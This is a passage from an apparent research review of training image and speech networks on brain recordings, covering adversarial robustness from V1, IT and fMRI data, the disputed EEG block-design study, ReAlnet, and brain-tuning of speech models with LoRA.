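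Safarani and colleagues tested the network on 14 kinds of distortion at five strengths, all absent from its training data. They divided its accuracy on each distortion by that of an ordinary VGG-19 and averaged the 14 ratios, which gave a robustness score of 118%. The network did better than the VGG-19 on nine distortions, mostly kinds of noise, blur and digital artefact, but not on simulated weather. When they trained on the actual recordings instead of the predictor's responses, the score was 109%. The recordings were noisier, covered fewer pictures and did not use the Tiny ImageNet versions.

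These scores are ratios to an ordinary network's accuracy. If an ordinary network recognised 20% of blurred pictures, a score of 118% would mean 23.6%, a gain of 3.6 points. On undistorted pictures, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 46.3%. The roadmap's table lists an accuracy gain of "+9.0%" for the experiment, which probably comes from the 109% score. If so, it is a relative improvement, not a gain in percentage points, and comes from the weaker of the two versions.

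### Inferior temporal cortex

Neurons in V1 respond to simple local features such as edges. Inferior temporal (IT) cortex is a later stage of the visual system and is critical for recognising objects. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from IT cortex to further train CORnet-S, a network already trained on ImageNet, with a centred kernel alignment (CKA) loss. According to the roadmap, the recordings cover 188 neurons and 2,880 greyscale pictures.

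To test the network, Dapello and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the alteration within a limit. They reported that the network became more robust and that its behaviour became more like that of people. Mineault and colleagues list these gains in accuracy under attack:

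| Test pictures | Limit on the attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in the recordings | 0.001 per pixel | 20.9 |
| Same kind as in the recordings | 0.25 in overall size (L2) | 13.3 |
| Another collection, COCO | 0.002 per pixel | 11.1 |
| Another collection, COCO | 0.2 in overall size (L2) | 9.6 |

The gains were smaller on COCO, but the attack limits also differ, so the table does not show how much the benefit shrinks on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The attacks were also weak, since a common limit for nearly invisible attacks is 3/255, or about 0.012 per pixel, six to twelve times the limits here.

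The roadmap lists larger gains, up to 37.1 points, for networks with a fixed first stage hand-designed to imitate V1. The gains aren't directly comparable because the tests were different, but general knowledge of how V1 works may be at least as useful as a brain loss.

### How clean pictures could teach robustness

The animals in all three experiments saw only clean pictures, so the recordings contain no information about how the cortex responds to noise or adversarial attacks. It is not obvious why imitating these recordings should help a classifier handle either.

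One possible reason is that a network can classify clean pictures correctly by relying on features that an attack can change. Suppose it recognises dogs by adding a score for their outline to a score for the fine texture of their fur. Each score is 1 for a typical dog and 0 for other objects, and the network answers "dog" when the total exceeds 1. A typical dog therefore scores 2, but an attack that lowers its texture score by 1.2 reduces the total to 0.8, so the network no longer answers "dog".

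Now suppose that an animal's cortex responds nearly the same way to two clean pictures of dogs with different fur. The network responds differently to them, so training with the brain loss reduces its reliance on texture. If the weight on texture drops to 0.2, a dog scores 1.2 and the threshold can move to 0.6. The same attack now lowers the score by only 0.24, to 0.96, so the network still classifies the picture as a dog, even though it was not trained on attacked pictures.

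This works only if the pictures shown during the recordings allow the fragile feature to be told apart from others. If every dog in them had the same fur, the brain loss could not separate reliance on outline from reliance on texture. Adversarial attacks can exploit patterns that natural photographs rarely contain, so brain responses to clean photographs may only weakly constrain how the model handles those patterns. That would fit the results from mouse V1, where robustness improved a lot against random noise but only a little against attacks.

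A network can learn robustness from another network's responses to clean pictures. Safarani and colleagues trained the early layers of a network directly on the distortions, then collected its responses to clean pictures. A second network learned to predict these responses without ever seeing a distorted picture, and in most cases it was nearly as robust as the first.

The simulations by Mineault and colleagues gave a similar result for attacks. Their teacher was robust because of adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the network to answer them correctly. The students were trained with an RSA-based loss to match the teacher's representations of clean examples in three layers. With the smallest dataset, this raised their accuracy under attack from 45% to 62%, compared with 68% for adversarial training. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial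 training alone by at most one percentage point. Even that gain has some value, because the roadmap estimates that gaining a point through adversarial training alone takes roughly twice the computation.

But these teachers were networks that the researchers had made robust. The benefit also disappeared when the teacher's activity was too noisy. This is consistent with the failure of the raw mouse recordings and helps explain why both V1 experiments did better with a response predictor.

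### Whether the brain's content mattered

Shuffled controls gave mixed results on this question:

| Experiment and measure | Ordinary network | Shuffled brain data | Brain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1: smallest successful attack, largest pixel change | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0034 |
| Mouse V1: smallest successful attack, overall size (L2) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Monkey V1: robustness score | 100% | 98% | 118% |

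In the mouse experiment, shuffled data produced about half as much improvement against attacks as the real data. Li and colleagues also replaced the mouse similarities with those from a layer of an ordinary VGG-19, which earlier research had found to resemble V1 most closely. The VGG-19 similarities worked no better than shuffled data against attacks. Both controls also helped against random noise, but less than the mouse data did.

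Shuffling the brain responses removed the whole benefit in the monkey experiment. This is limited evidence that the content of the responses matters, because shuffled responses are unrelated to the pictures and no network can predict them for new pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 49.3% to 44.7% with this control, so the impossible task may have damaged the shared layers. The comparison shows that a predictable target is better than an unpredictable one. A control with predictable targets from an ordinary network would have been more informative.

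Safarani and colleagues also varied the mixture of classification and neural data. The networks that predicted V1 better were more robust, even after accounting for differences in clean accuracy. We would expect this if the content of the neural data mattered, but it is only a correlation.

The monkey V1 data that Federer and colleagues used also improved a deeper network, VGG-16, and made training less sensitive to wrong labels. But their shuffled data had done almost as well as the real data. According to Kapitonova and Ball's survey of earlier work, Pirlot and colleagues matched only a shared subspace and reported better classification and more resistance to the attacks they tried.

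The most direct challenge to the mouse result came from Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*. They found that the mouse similarities correlated at 0.83 with similarities calculated from the pixels of the photographs. They then kept the loss from the 2019 experiment but replaced the mouse similarities with the pixel similarities. This made the classifier somewhat more robust to random noise and one kind of attack, but not to another.

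They then simplified the target. The network had to represent two pictures as the same if their pixel similarity was above 0.8, as opposites if it was below −0.8, and as unrelated otherwise. Networks trained with this rule were about as robust as those trained on mouse data. As few as 100 pictures were enough for a noticeable gain.

A noisy copy of a photograph has almost the same pixels as the original, so the rule should help by training the network to ignore small differences between pictures. The rule may also explain part of the benefit of shuffled data. After researchers subtract the average response, most pairs of pictures should have similarities near zero, so a shuffled target also trains the network to represent most pictures differently.

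The two methods may have made the networks equally robust in different ways. But neither gave any protection against SimBA, an attack that tries one small change after another and keeps those that reduce the network's confidence. This shared weakness would be expected if both losses had much the same effect on the network. Either way, the same robustness could be achieved without mouse data. That might not be true of data from IT, where responses depend less directly on the pixels.

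### Coarse features and human fMRI

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023), Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues proposed that brain-trained networks are more robust partly because they inherit a preference for low spatial frequencies. These are the gradual changes in brightness that form a picture's coarse layout, while high frequencies carry fine detail. A network that relies on the layout should lose less accuracy when noise or an attack disturbs the detail.

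Other findings fit this explanation. The pixel rule also shifted networks towards low frequencies, and Attias and colleagues found that it helped most against distortions of fine detail. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) found that robust networks matched the preferred spatial frequencies of macaque V1 neurons more closely than non-robust networks did. If this explanation were complete, developers could get the benefit by altering the training pictures, without recording from an animal.

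Safarani and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt that the monkey-trained network merely blurred its input. They searched for images that had limited contrast but produced nearly the same activity in the shared layers as a noisy photograph. Such an image can reproduce only the parts of the photograph to which the layers are most sensitive. For the monkey-trained network, the image had clearer edges and less background noise than a version of the noisy photograph adjusted to have the same mixture of frequencies. It also emphasised the parts of a scene that are likely to attract a viewer's gaze.

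*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) matched networks to human fMRI responses, a method called neural guidance. Networks were more robust when matched to later regions of the visual system. Kapitonova and Ball describe a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues that found the same dependence on brain area using both responses from fMRI-based predictors and the geometry of whole categories.

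*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used networks of this kind to test the low-frequency explanation. Each network learned to classify ImageNet images while matching its second-to-last layer to activity in one of seven brain regions. Networks matched to the temporal-occipital region were more robust than those matched to V1, and training on random noise or shuffled scans did not give the same gains. This is the best evidence in this line of work that the content of the recordings matters, because the effect of generic regularisation should not depend on which region the data come from.

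A simpler possible explanation is that the scans helped mainly by conveying which categories belong together, which people could supply without a scanner. Late visual regions group pictures by category, as a classifier needs to do in its second-to-last layer. Earlier work by the group found that coarse geometric properties of the human representations were enough to reproduce the robustness benefits qualitatively.

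Shao and colleagues measured which spatial frequencies each network relied on by analysing the image alterations that fooled it, because an efficient attack concentrates on the features to which a network is most sensitive. Across the guided and control networks, robustness correlated at 0.87 with reliance on very low frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per picture, and at 0.98 with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles. Other research had found this middle band critical for human object recognition.

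The researchers then trained ordinary networks to rely on these bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions that had everything outside the chosen band scrambled. Low-frequency training made the networks modestly more robust, even though it shifted their reliance much further than neural guidance had. Training on the middle band made them less robust, despite its near-perfect correlation, and so did training on both bands.

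Shao and colleagues also tried the reverse, scrambling only one band during training. Robustness fell when they scrambled the middle band, but it fell further with the lowest frequencies. The distances between pictures in the frequency-trained networks also did not become much closer to those in the human brain. They conclude that the change in frequency is mostly a side effect of learning more human-like representations. They suspect that robustness comes from the way the brain separates categories, with the pictures of each category in a compact group.

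The experiment is good evidence against frequency as the main cause in networks guided by fMRI. It is weaker evidence against that explanation for the mouse experiment, where the brain data came from V1 and a rule about pixels worked as well. The experiment is also limited because training on altered pictures pushes a whole network towards one frequency band, while neurons within a single brain region prefer many different frequencies.

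### The comparison with adversarial training

An ordinary network is a weak baseline because developers can already use adversarial training to resist attacks. Li and colleagues reported in 2019 that fooling an adversarially trained network took a median pixel change of 0.029, more than eight times the 0.0034 needed to fool their own network. They argued that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and specialises in the kind of attack it uses, so the resulting networks can be less robust when the size of an attack is measured differently. Their own method did not target any particular attack. They suggested combining the two methods, which later simulations with an artificial teacher found added at most one extra point.

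Attias and colleagues compared their pixel rule with three networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench, which other researchers had trained for robustness between 2019 and 2021. The rule did not match these networks on strongly distorted pictures. Mouse data would probably have fallen short too, since the rule performed about as well as mouse data in their other tests.

Most other studies do not compare neural guidance with adversarial training. In their 2024 fMRI preprint, Shao and colleagues call neural guidance superior to conventional methods, but the controls they list for their guided networks are an ordinary network, random noise and shuffled scans. Outperforming these controls does not show that guidance is better than adversarial training.

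It is also unclear whether single neurons in the cortex are more robust than units in adversarially trained networks. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) compared the sensitivity of artificial units with that of neurons in macaque IT and reported that units in adversarially trained networks were at least as robust. If that is right, copying IT neurons could not make a network more robust on this measure than adversarial training does. People's resistance to attacks might then depend on how the brain combines the activity of many neurons, which a loss based on a few hundred of them could easily miss.

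Networks can also become robust without becoming more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with recordings from macaque V4, an intermediate visual area, and IT. These networks were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, although they had become much less similar to ordinary networks. The V1 study, by contrast, found that robust networks were tuned to more brain-like frequencies. The two studies used different measures and different brain areas, but together they suggest that robustness to small alterations constrains early features more than the later representation of objects.

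As of 2026, the evidence suggests that brain recordings can make an ordinary classifier more robust. With human fMRI, the benefit depends on the brain region and on matching the scans to the right pictures. None of these experiments shows brain data improving on adversarial training for real photographs.

Mineault and colleagues recommend that future experiments record how the cortex responds to pictures altered by adversarial attacks, which would give networks direct information about the changes they need to resist. They also recommend comparing the results with the best existing defences. In 2024, they knew of no one who had trained a network to imitate neural data on a large scale and then tested whether it was robust.

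## Image models trained on human EEG

EEG is a cheap way to record many responses from healthy people, and one participant can view tens of thousands of briefly shown pictures. But the voltage on the scalp also changes slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, and a network can learn those changes instead of the responses to the pictures. This probably happened in a 2017 experiment whose results are still disputed. The dispute is also useful for judging ReAlnet, a later image network trained to generate people's EEG responses.

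### Features derived from EEG

In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, 50 from each of 40 classes. Each photograph appeared once, for half a second. They trained a network to name the class from 440 milliseconds of EEG, and it was right in 82.9% of test trials. Guessing would give 2.5%, and the best earlier result they cited was 29% with at most 12 classes.

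They treated the network's output, a list of 128 numbers, as the brain's description of a picture. They then trained an image model to produce the same numbers from the picture alone, so it could describe new pictures without any EEG. On 30 classes from another collection, Caltech 101, the same kind of simple classifier reached 89.7% accuracy with these descriptions and 92.6% with the ordinary output of GoogleNet, the image network on which the descriptions were built. The brain-derived features were therefore competitive at best, and the case for them depended on the remarkable accuracy of the EEG decoding.

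### How timing gave the class away

In *Training on the test set?* (2018), Li, Johansen and colleagues traced that accuracy to the order in which the pictures were shown. All 50 pictures of a class had appeared in one 25-second block, followed by 10 seconds of blank screen and then the next class. The journal version of the paper is titled *The perils and pitfalls of block design for EEG classification experiments*.

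The voltage at an electrode drifts over seconds and minutes, for example as a person becomes drowsy, but may change little within a block. Suppose it stays near 3 microvolts while someone looks at dogs and near −2 while they look at pianos a few minutes later. Spampinato and colleagues divided the trials of every block among the training, validation and test sets, so a classifier could learn from the training trials that 3 means "dog" and −2 means "piano". A test trial from the dog block was recorded within seconds of some of those training trials, so its voltage is also about 3, and the classifier would label it "dog" even if the participant's eyes had been closed.

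In the original data, a single millisecond of signal from a random moment in each trial was enough for 92.9% accuracy. The visual response to a picture changes from moment to moment, so one reading at an unknown time should be a poor guide to what the person saw, but it is enough to measure the level of a slow drift.

Li and colleagues then recorded EEG from a new participant who viewed the same 2,000 photographs twice, once in blocks and once in random order. The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers: an LSTM (the type of network used in 2017, which processes a signal step by step), a simple linear classifier and a convolutional network.

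| Recording and labels | LSTM | Linear classifier | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, classes in blocks | 93.7% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| New data, classes in blocks | 63.1% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| New data, random order | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| New data, random order, one arbitrary label per block | 76.7% | 100.0% | 95.4% |

The most important result is in the last row, which uses the randomised recording. This recording also had groups of 50 pictures separated by blank screens, but each group mixed many classes. Li and colleagues gave all the trials in a group the same made-up label, whatever the pictures showed. The classifiers identified these labels about as well as the real classes in the block recording, although the labels indicated only when a trial took place.

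Filtering out the slow part of the signal only partly solves the problem. It lowered the original network's accuracy on the original data from about 93% to about 30%. The 2017 paper described such a filter, but Spampinato told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint and the team had not applied it. In the new recordings, the convolutional network still reached 60.5% with blocks and 47.7% with the arbitrary labels after filtering. Faster parts of the signal must therefore also have differed between blocks.

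When Li and colleagues trained on five of the original participants and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to around 3%. This is weaker evidence because EEG patterns differ between people, so even a classifier that had learned real information about the pictures might fail on a new person.

### The reply

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues replied in *Correct block design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They reported accuracy of about 50% on their data, lower than before but far above chance. They also tested the signal recorded during the blank screens between blocks. If drift alone identified a block, a classifier should also have been able to identify it from the neighbouring blank screens, but accuracy there was close to chance. They blamed the strong drift in Li and colleagues' data on recording for more than 20 minutes without a break. Their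 own recording had been split into four sessions of about six minutes.

The point about session length has some merit. The new data also came from one person who saw each picture once, so EEG may still contain information about object classes despite the failure with random order. Decoding has improved greatly since Li and colleagues judged the task well beyond the state of the art. *Aligning What EEG Can See* (2026) reports 84.6% accuracy in zero-shot decoding, in which the decoder must recognise things it was not trained on.

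But an accuracy of 50% is hard to interpret when test and training trials come from the same blocks, because classifiers trained on meaningless labels did nearly as well on filtered data. The blank-screen result is harder to dismiss, but watching 50 similar pictures in a row could put a person in a state that ends when the pictures stop. A classifier could identify the block from that state, even though the state would be absent from the blank-screen recordings. In their 2026 survey of the field, Kapitonova and Ball still describe the interpretation of this work as disputed.

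### Random codes in place of the brain

The image model had another weakness that better recordings would not have fixed. Spampinato and colleagues had trained the EEG network to classify recordings by image class, so its 128 output numbers contained little besides the class. For a typical picture, one of the first 40 numbers was high and nearly all the others were close to zero. An image model trained to match this output therefore learns the class label in a different format.

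Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the EEG codes with random ones. They drew a random list of 128 numbers for each class and added noise to create a separate version for each picture and participant. They then trained an image model on these codes in the same way as on the EEG codes. On Caltech 101, a classifier using the resulting features reached 95.9%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary output of the same image network, VGG-16. Since the EEG features had scored slightly below their own baseline, there is no evidence that the brain data helped. The usual shuffled control would not have revealed this, because shuffling also destroys the grouping by class.

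The dispute yields several rules for collecting and testing such data. Pictures of different classes should appear in random order, so that the time of a trial doesn't reveal its class. Test recordings should come from different sessions than the training recordings, because trials from one session can share a drift even when the order is random. Testing on new people and with another recording method is stronger, since one person's fMRI does not contain the drift in another person's EEG. A training target taken from brain recordings should also do better than an artificial target that groups the pictures in the same way.

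### How ReAlnet learns from EEG

Lu, Wang and Golomb (2024), in *Achieving more human brain-like vision via human EEG representational alignment*, trained an image network to generate the EEG signal, which contains more information than a class label. They started with CORnet-S, the network that Dapello and colleagues had trained on monkey recordings. Its four main layers are named after stages of the visual system: V1, V2, V4 and IT.

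The EEG came from THINGS EEG2, a public dataset in which ten people viewed object photographs in rapid succession, with each photograph shown for 100 milliseconds. The training set has 16,540 pictures from 1,654 categories, each shown four times to every participant. The test set has 200 pictures from 200 other categories, each shown 80 times. Lu and colleagues averaged the responses to repeated showings of each picture. They used only the first 200 milliseconds of the response, sampled 20 times, from 17 electrodes at the back of the head. The target for each picture was 17 × 20 = 340 numbers.

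Each of the four layers feeds a small added network with 128 outputs. A final layer combines these 512 values into a predicted EEG response, so the brain loss can change every stage of the network at once. The full objective is:

L = L_class + 100 · (L_error + L_contrast)

L_contrast = 1 − r_same + r_different

L_error is the average squared difference between the generated and real EEG. In the contrastive term, L_contrast, r_same is the average correlation between a generated response and the real response to the same picture, and r_different is the average correlation with responses to other pictures. This term matters because much of the EEG response is the same for any picture that suddenly appears. If a network generated the same average response for every picture, r_same and r_different would be about equal and L_contrast would stay near 1. Because so much of the response is shared,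 the correlation of 0.78 between generated and real EEG on the test pictures probably overstates how much the network had learned about individual pictures.

The THINGS photographs have no ImageNet labels, so training used the original CORnet's predictions as labels. ImageNet accuracy fell to 69.3%. It fell by a similar amount in a version trained on the same photographs without EEG, so the substitute labels probably caused the drop.

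### How large the gains are

Lu and colleagues trained one network per participant and used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each network with that person's EEG on the test pictures. All ten networks matched the EEG better than the original CORnet did. At the moment of best match, the correlation rose by at most 0.06, and by at most 40% of its original value. If both figures describe the same layer, the correlation rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. Ranking the distances between pictures in the network would then account for about 4% of the variation in the ranked EEG distances, up from 2%.

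The effect size looks very large by comparison, with a Cohen's d of 3.8. Cohen's d divides the average gain by the spread among the networks. That spread was small because all ten networks started from identical weights and saw identical pictures, so even a slight gain produced a large d.

Lu and colleagues give no noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much room for improvement was left. A score of 0.21 would be 70% of a ceiling of 0.3 but only about a quarter of a ceiling of 0.8. Lu and Golomb (2025) added a noise ceiling to a study that used the same EEG dataset, *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, and an eLife reviewer wrote that it had made the work more robust. A noise ceiling could presumably be added for ReAlnet too.

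The networks also improved on CORnet's match to fMRI from three people who had not taken part in the EEG experiment. In tests with 50 natural photographs and five visual regions, ReAlnets scored significantly higher than CORnet in 13 of the 15 combinations of person and region, and significantly lower in one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the absolute differences are small. Across the ten networks, the gains on EEG and fMRI correlated at 0.92, so participants whose data produced larger gains on EEG also tended to produce larger gains on fMRI.

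*Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* reports transfer in the opposite direction, from fMRI to EEG. Versions of CORnet trained on fMRI matched the EEG of the ten THINGS participants better than the original CORnet did, mostly in the later layers.

Evidence for more human-like behaviour is much weaker. Lu and colleagues averaged two behavioural tests from Brain-Score, a public platform for comparing networks with primate vision, and found a significant gain (p = 0.022). But they tried four weights for the EEG term, and only a weight of 100 improved behaviour significantly, which was one reason they recommended it. A strict correction for four attempts would raise the p-value to about 0.09. A single network trained on all ten people's EEG did slightly worse than CORnet on the behavioural tests, and a version built on another network, ResNet-18, showed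 no significant gain on average. An earlier version of the preprint, *ReAlnet* (2024), also claimed better resistance to adversarial attacks, but the later version omits this result.

### Which parts of the EEG mattered

Four further sets of networks show which parts of the training were necessary:

| Training | Match to EEG, compared with CORnet | Match to other people's fMRI, compared with CORnet |
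|---|---|---|
| Full ReAlnet | Higher | Higher |
| No contrastive term | Higher, by a similar amount | Higher, but by less |
| No squared-error term | No significant change | Lower |
| EEG assigned to the wrong pictures | No significant change | Lower |
| Time points of each EEG response scrambled | No significant change | Lower |

The networks with mismatched EEG were trained on the same new photographs as ReAlnet but did not improve, so the photographs were not the source of ReAlnet's improvement. The result with scrambled time points suggests that the timing of the response matters too.

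What the networks learned is less clear. In ReAlnet's last visual layer, information about whether an object was food, artificial or electronic increased most. The increase for food shrank but persisted when Lu and colleagues removed all food pictures from the training set. Networks trained on scrambled EEG showed some of the same changes to a lesser extent, so the changes can't all be due to the content of the recordings.

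*Aligning What EEG Can See* argues that EEG reflects the overall structure of a picture more reliably than its meaning. The ResNet-18 version of ReAlnet fits this view. In all three people, it matched the early visual areas V1 to V3 better than the original network did, but matched the lateral occipital complex, a later region involved in recognising objects, significantly worse. The CORnet version's match to that later region, however, improved in two of the three people.

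### ReAlnet and the block confound

Lu and colleagues do not state the order in which the pictures appeared or whether the training and test recordings came from separate sessions, so the paper alone does not show that ReAlnet meets those two rules. It clearly meets the third, because its gains carry over to new categories, new people and another recording method. Drift in one participant's EEG is a poor explanation for the main result, because it is very unlikely to make a network resemble a different person's fMRI.

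The ReAlnet study, however, did not include a comparison with a network trained on an artificial target. EEG responses to pictures of the same kind of object may resemble each other, so training on 1,654 categories could improve a network's match to the brain just by teaching it finer distinctions than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Neither control with altered EEG tests this, because mismatched EEG no longer groups the pictures by category, and scrambling the time points disrupts much of any grouping that depends on timing. Training on a random code for each category, like the one Li and colleagues used, would test whether ReAlnet learned more from the brain than which objects belong together.

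## Speech models trained on fMRI

Several speech studies have compared training a model on fMRI with training the same model on another rich target, the internal activity of a text model. The ReAlnet study did not include such a comparison. Training a speech model on fMRI might improve its predictions of brain activity in the people whose scans it learned from, its predictions for other people, or its performance on ordinary tasks such as recognising words. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

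### How brain-tuning works

Speech models predict activity in the brain's language regions fairly well. Earlier research found that they do so mostly through the sound of speech, such as which speech sounds follow one another, and only a little through its meaning. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried to correct this by training speech models on fMRI recordings.

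The researchers used three models, each with about 90 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths). Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT had learned from 960 hours of audio without transcripts, by predicting hidden stretches of it. Whisper had learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text, and the researchers used only its encoder, the part that processes the sound. The fMRI came from a public dataset in which eight people listened to 27 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Each person listened for 6.4 hours, equal to 0.7% of the audio time used to train Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT.

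During brain-tuning, the model processes a stretch of a story and produces a series of outputs. A pooling step averages them, and an added linear layer turns the average into a predicted response for each selected voxel. Training minimises the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded responses, with no task term, as in Schwartz and colleagues' work with BERT. Training updates the added layer and all 12 transformer layers, but not the first stage, which processes the raw sound. Moussa and colleagues tuned a separate model for each listener on 24 stories, used two more to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining one.

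They selected voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4, which left 30,000 to 50,000 per person. Most of these were in what they call late language regions, areas of temporal, parietal and frontal cortex that help process meaning. Auditory cortex, which processes sound, is much smaller and contributed far fewer.

A speech sound can last less than a tenth of a second, but the scanner took one image every two seconds, and the blood oxygen signal lags the neurons by several seconds. Moussa and colleagues therefore moved a 16-second window across the audio in steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives about 20 windows per image, and used a smoothing filter to reduce them to one. They also let each response depend on the previous ten seconds. Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, handle the delay in a simple way when they fit their encoding models:

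predicted response at time t = w₁·f(t − 2) + w₂·f(t − 4) + w₃·f(t − 6) + w₄·f(t − 8)

Here f is the list of the model's features at a given second, and each w is a list of weights. If a voxel responds most strongly six seconds after a word, the fitted weights are largest in w₃.

### Small updates are enough

A few hours of noisy scans are little data for adjusting 90 million parameters. Vattikonda and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large table of weights W and adds a correction made from two thin tables:

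W_new = W + BA

They used WavLM, a relative of HuBERT. Each table they corrected has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. With a rank of 4, B is 768 × 4 and A is 4 × 768, so the correction has only 6,144 adjustable numbers. They corrected three tables in each of nine layers, so the 27 corrections have about 166,000 adjustable numbers in total. The layer that predicts the voxels has another 8.5 to 9.9 million.

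Models with these small corrections predicted fMRI about as well as fully retrained models. Their training was more stable but took more passes through the data.

The same holds for much larger models. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted the fMRI of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*, using models that process pictures, sound and text together. LoRA improved the predictions of all nine models they tried, which had between 4.7 and 104 billion parameters. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity for one of them, Qwen3-Omni, with a simple linear readout:

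| Training | Numbers adjusted | Unseen episodes | Films unlike the training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 52 million | 0.287 | 0.187 |
| Readout and LoRA | 61 million | 0.322 | 0.222 |
| Whole model | 20.3 billion | 0.320 | 0.217 |

Retraining the whole model adjusted about 330 times as many parameters as LoRA did, with no benefit. This amount of scan data seems to support only a modest change to what a model has already learned.

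### Better predictions for the same listeners

After brain-tuning, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT matched the late language regions about 30% better on the held-out story. Whisper did not improve significantly, and no model improved in primary auditory cortex. As a control, Moussa and colleagues assigned blocks of the recordings to the wrong parts of the stories. Models trained on these mismatched pairs matched the brain worse than before tuning, so the improvement depended on pairing the recordings with the right parts of the stories.

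The researchers also tested whether the better match still came from the sound of speech. They estimated the part of a model's activity that a simple acoustic or phonetic feature could explain, subtracted it, and measured the match again. For example, a drop in the score from 0.40 to 0.20 would mean that half of the match depended on the feature. Brain-tuning reduced this dependence in the late language regions for all three models, including Whisper.

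Vattikonda and colleagues found a smaller average improvement, 12.5% across the whole cortex, after tuning on about 18 hours of stories per person. In auditory cortex the average improvement was only 4%, and predictions for its early areas got worse. The 12.5% figure and the earlier one cover different brain regions and layers, so they don't show which method is better.

Whole-cortex tuning probably helped less in auditory cortex than elsewhere because auditory cortex supplied at most 2,700 of more than 80,000 voxels and so had little influence on the loss. When Vattikonda and colleagues tuned only on auditory cortex, the improvement there rose to 5.5%. The rest of the cortex still improved by 11%, compared with 13% after whole-cortex tuning. What a model learns from fMRI therefore depends partly on how many voxels each region contributes.

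Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, examined the models layer by layer. Before tuning, the upper-middle layers of Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT matched the late language regions best, and the match declined towards the output. After tuning, the match mostly rose from layer to layer and was best near the output. Early layers remained the best source of information about the sound itself. They conclude that the tuned models follow more closely than the untuned ones the brain's order of processing, from sound to meaning.

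But the brain loss acts on the output of the last layer, and most of its voxels are in language regions. Any training that makes the last layer encode information about language might produce the same order, and the analysis compared the tuned models only with untuned ones. In *BrainWavLM*, Vattikonda and colleagues also trained a version of WavLM on the activity of a text model. It too lost acoustic information in its later layers and gained information about words, so the shift from sound to language doesn't require brain data.

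### New listeners

A tuned model could have learned peculiarities of one person's brain. To check, Vattikonda and colleagues used models tuned on one listener to predict the fMRI of two others. They fitted a new linear readout for each listener but did not tune the models again. Every combination improved on untuned WavLM by at least 7%.

The version trained on a text model used targets from LLaMA 33B, a large language model that received transcripts of the same stories, rather than fMRI. It improved predictions by 11.1% on average. Models tuned on another person's fMRI improved them by 7.7%, 9.9% and 10.6%, depending on whose scans they had learned from. Brain-tuning therefore beat training on the text model only when the speech model was tested on the person whose scans it had learned from.

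Training on several people should help, since the model can't rely on the peculiarities of one person's brain. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) tuned Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT on fMRI recordings of three people, who each listened to about 16 hours of stories. It mapped the three brains onto a common surface, so that one output layer could predict all of them, and updated the model on each person's response in turn. This worked better than averaging the responses first, which may discard useful individual differences.

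The tuned model matched brain activity up to 50% better than the untuned one. It also needed only about a fifth of the usual fMRI data from a new person to equal the untuned model's best score. For a listener with 6.4 hours of scans, that would be a little over an hour. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much. The reduction in data applies only to the final step, fitting a readout to the new listener, and the tuning first required 48 hours of scans from other people.

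The benefit also carried over to another dataset, in which 16 people had listened to a 56-minute story, and the model did almost as well there as one tuned on those people. In this study brain-tuning also matched the brain better than training on Llama 2, but that comparison used the same three people whose scans had trained the model. It therefore doesn't show whether training on several people's scans predicts a new person's brain responses better than training on text does.

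Moussa and Toneva later removed the need to fit a readout. Their *RABBiT* (2026) combines a brain-tuned Wav2Vec2.0 with an output layer that separates each region's response into a part that listeners share and a part specific to one person. They trained it on six people watching *Friends* and tested it on stories heard by 324 others. It predicted the average response of each group better than TRIBE v2, a much larger brain-prediction model. Without brain-tuning, the score fell to about 60% of its full value. Replacing Wav2Vec2.0 with a speech model more than three times as large made almost no difference.

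Averaging responses across a group removes most individual differences, so these scores mainly show how well the model predicts the responses listeners share. With five minutes of a person's scans, the model predicted that person's responses better than the general version did. The gains were largest in the higher language regions, where people differ most.

Ying and colleagues found similar transfer with Qwen3-Omni. They tuned the model on fMRI recordings from three people and fitted only a new readout for the fourth. The improvement for the fourth person was 97% as large as for people included in the training. Together, these studies are strong evidence that brain-tuning captures something common to many listeners.

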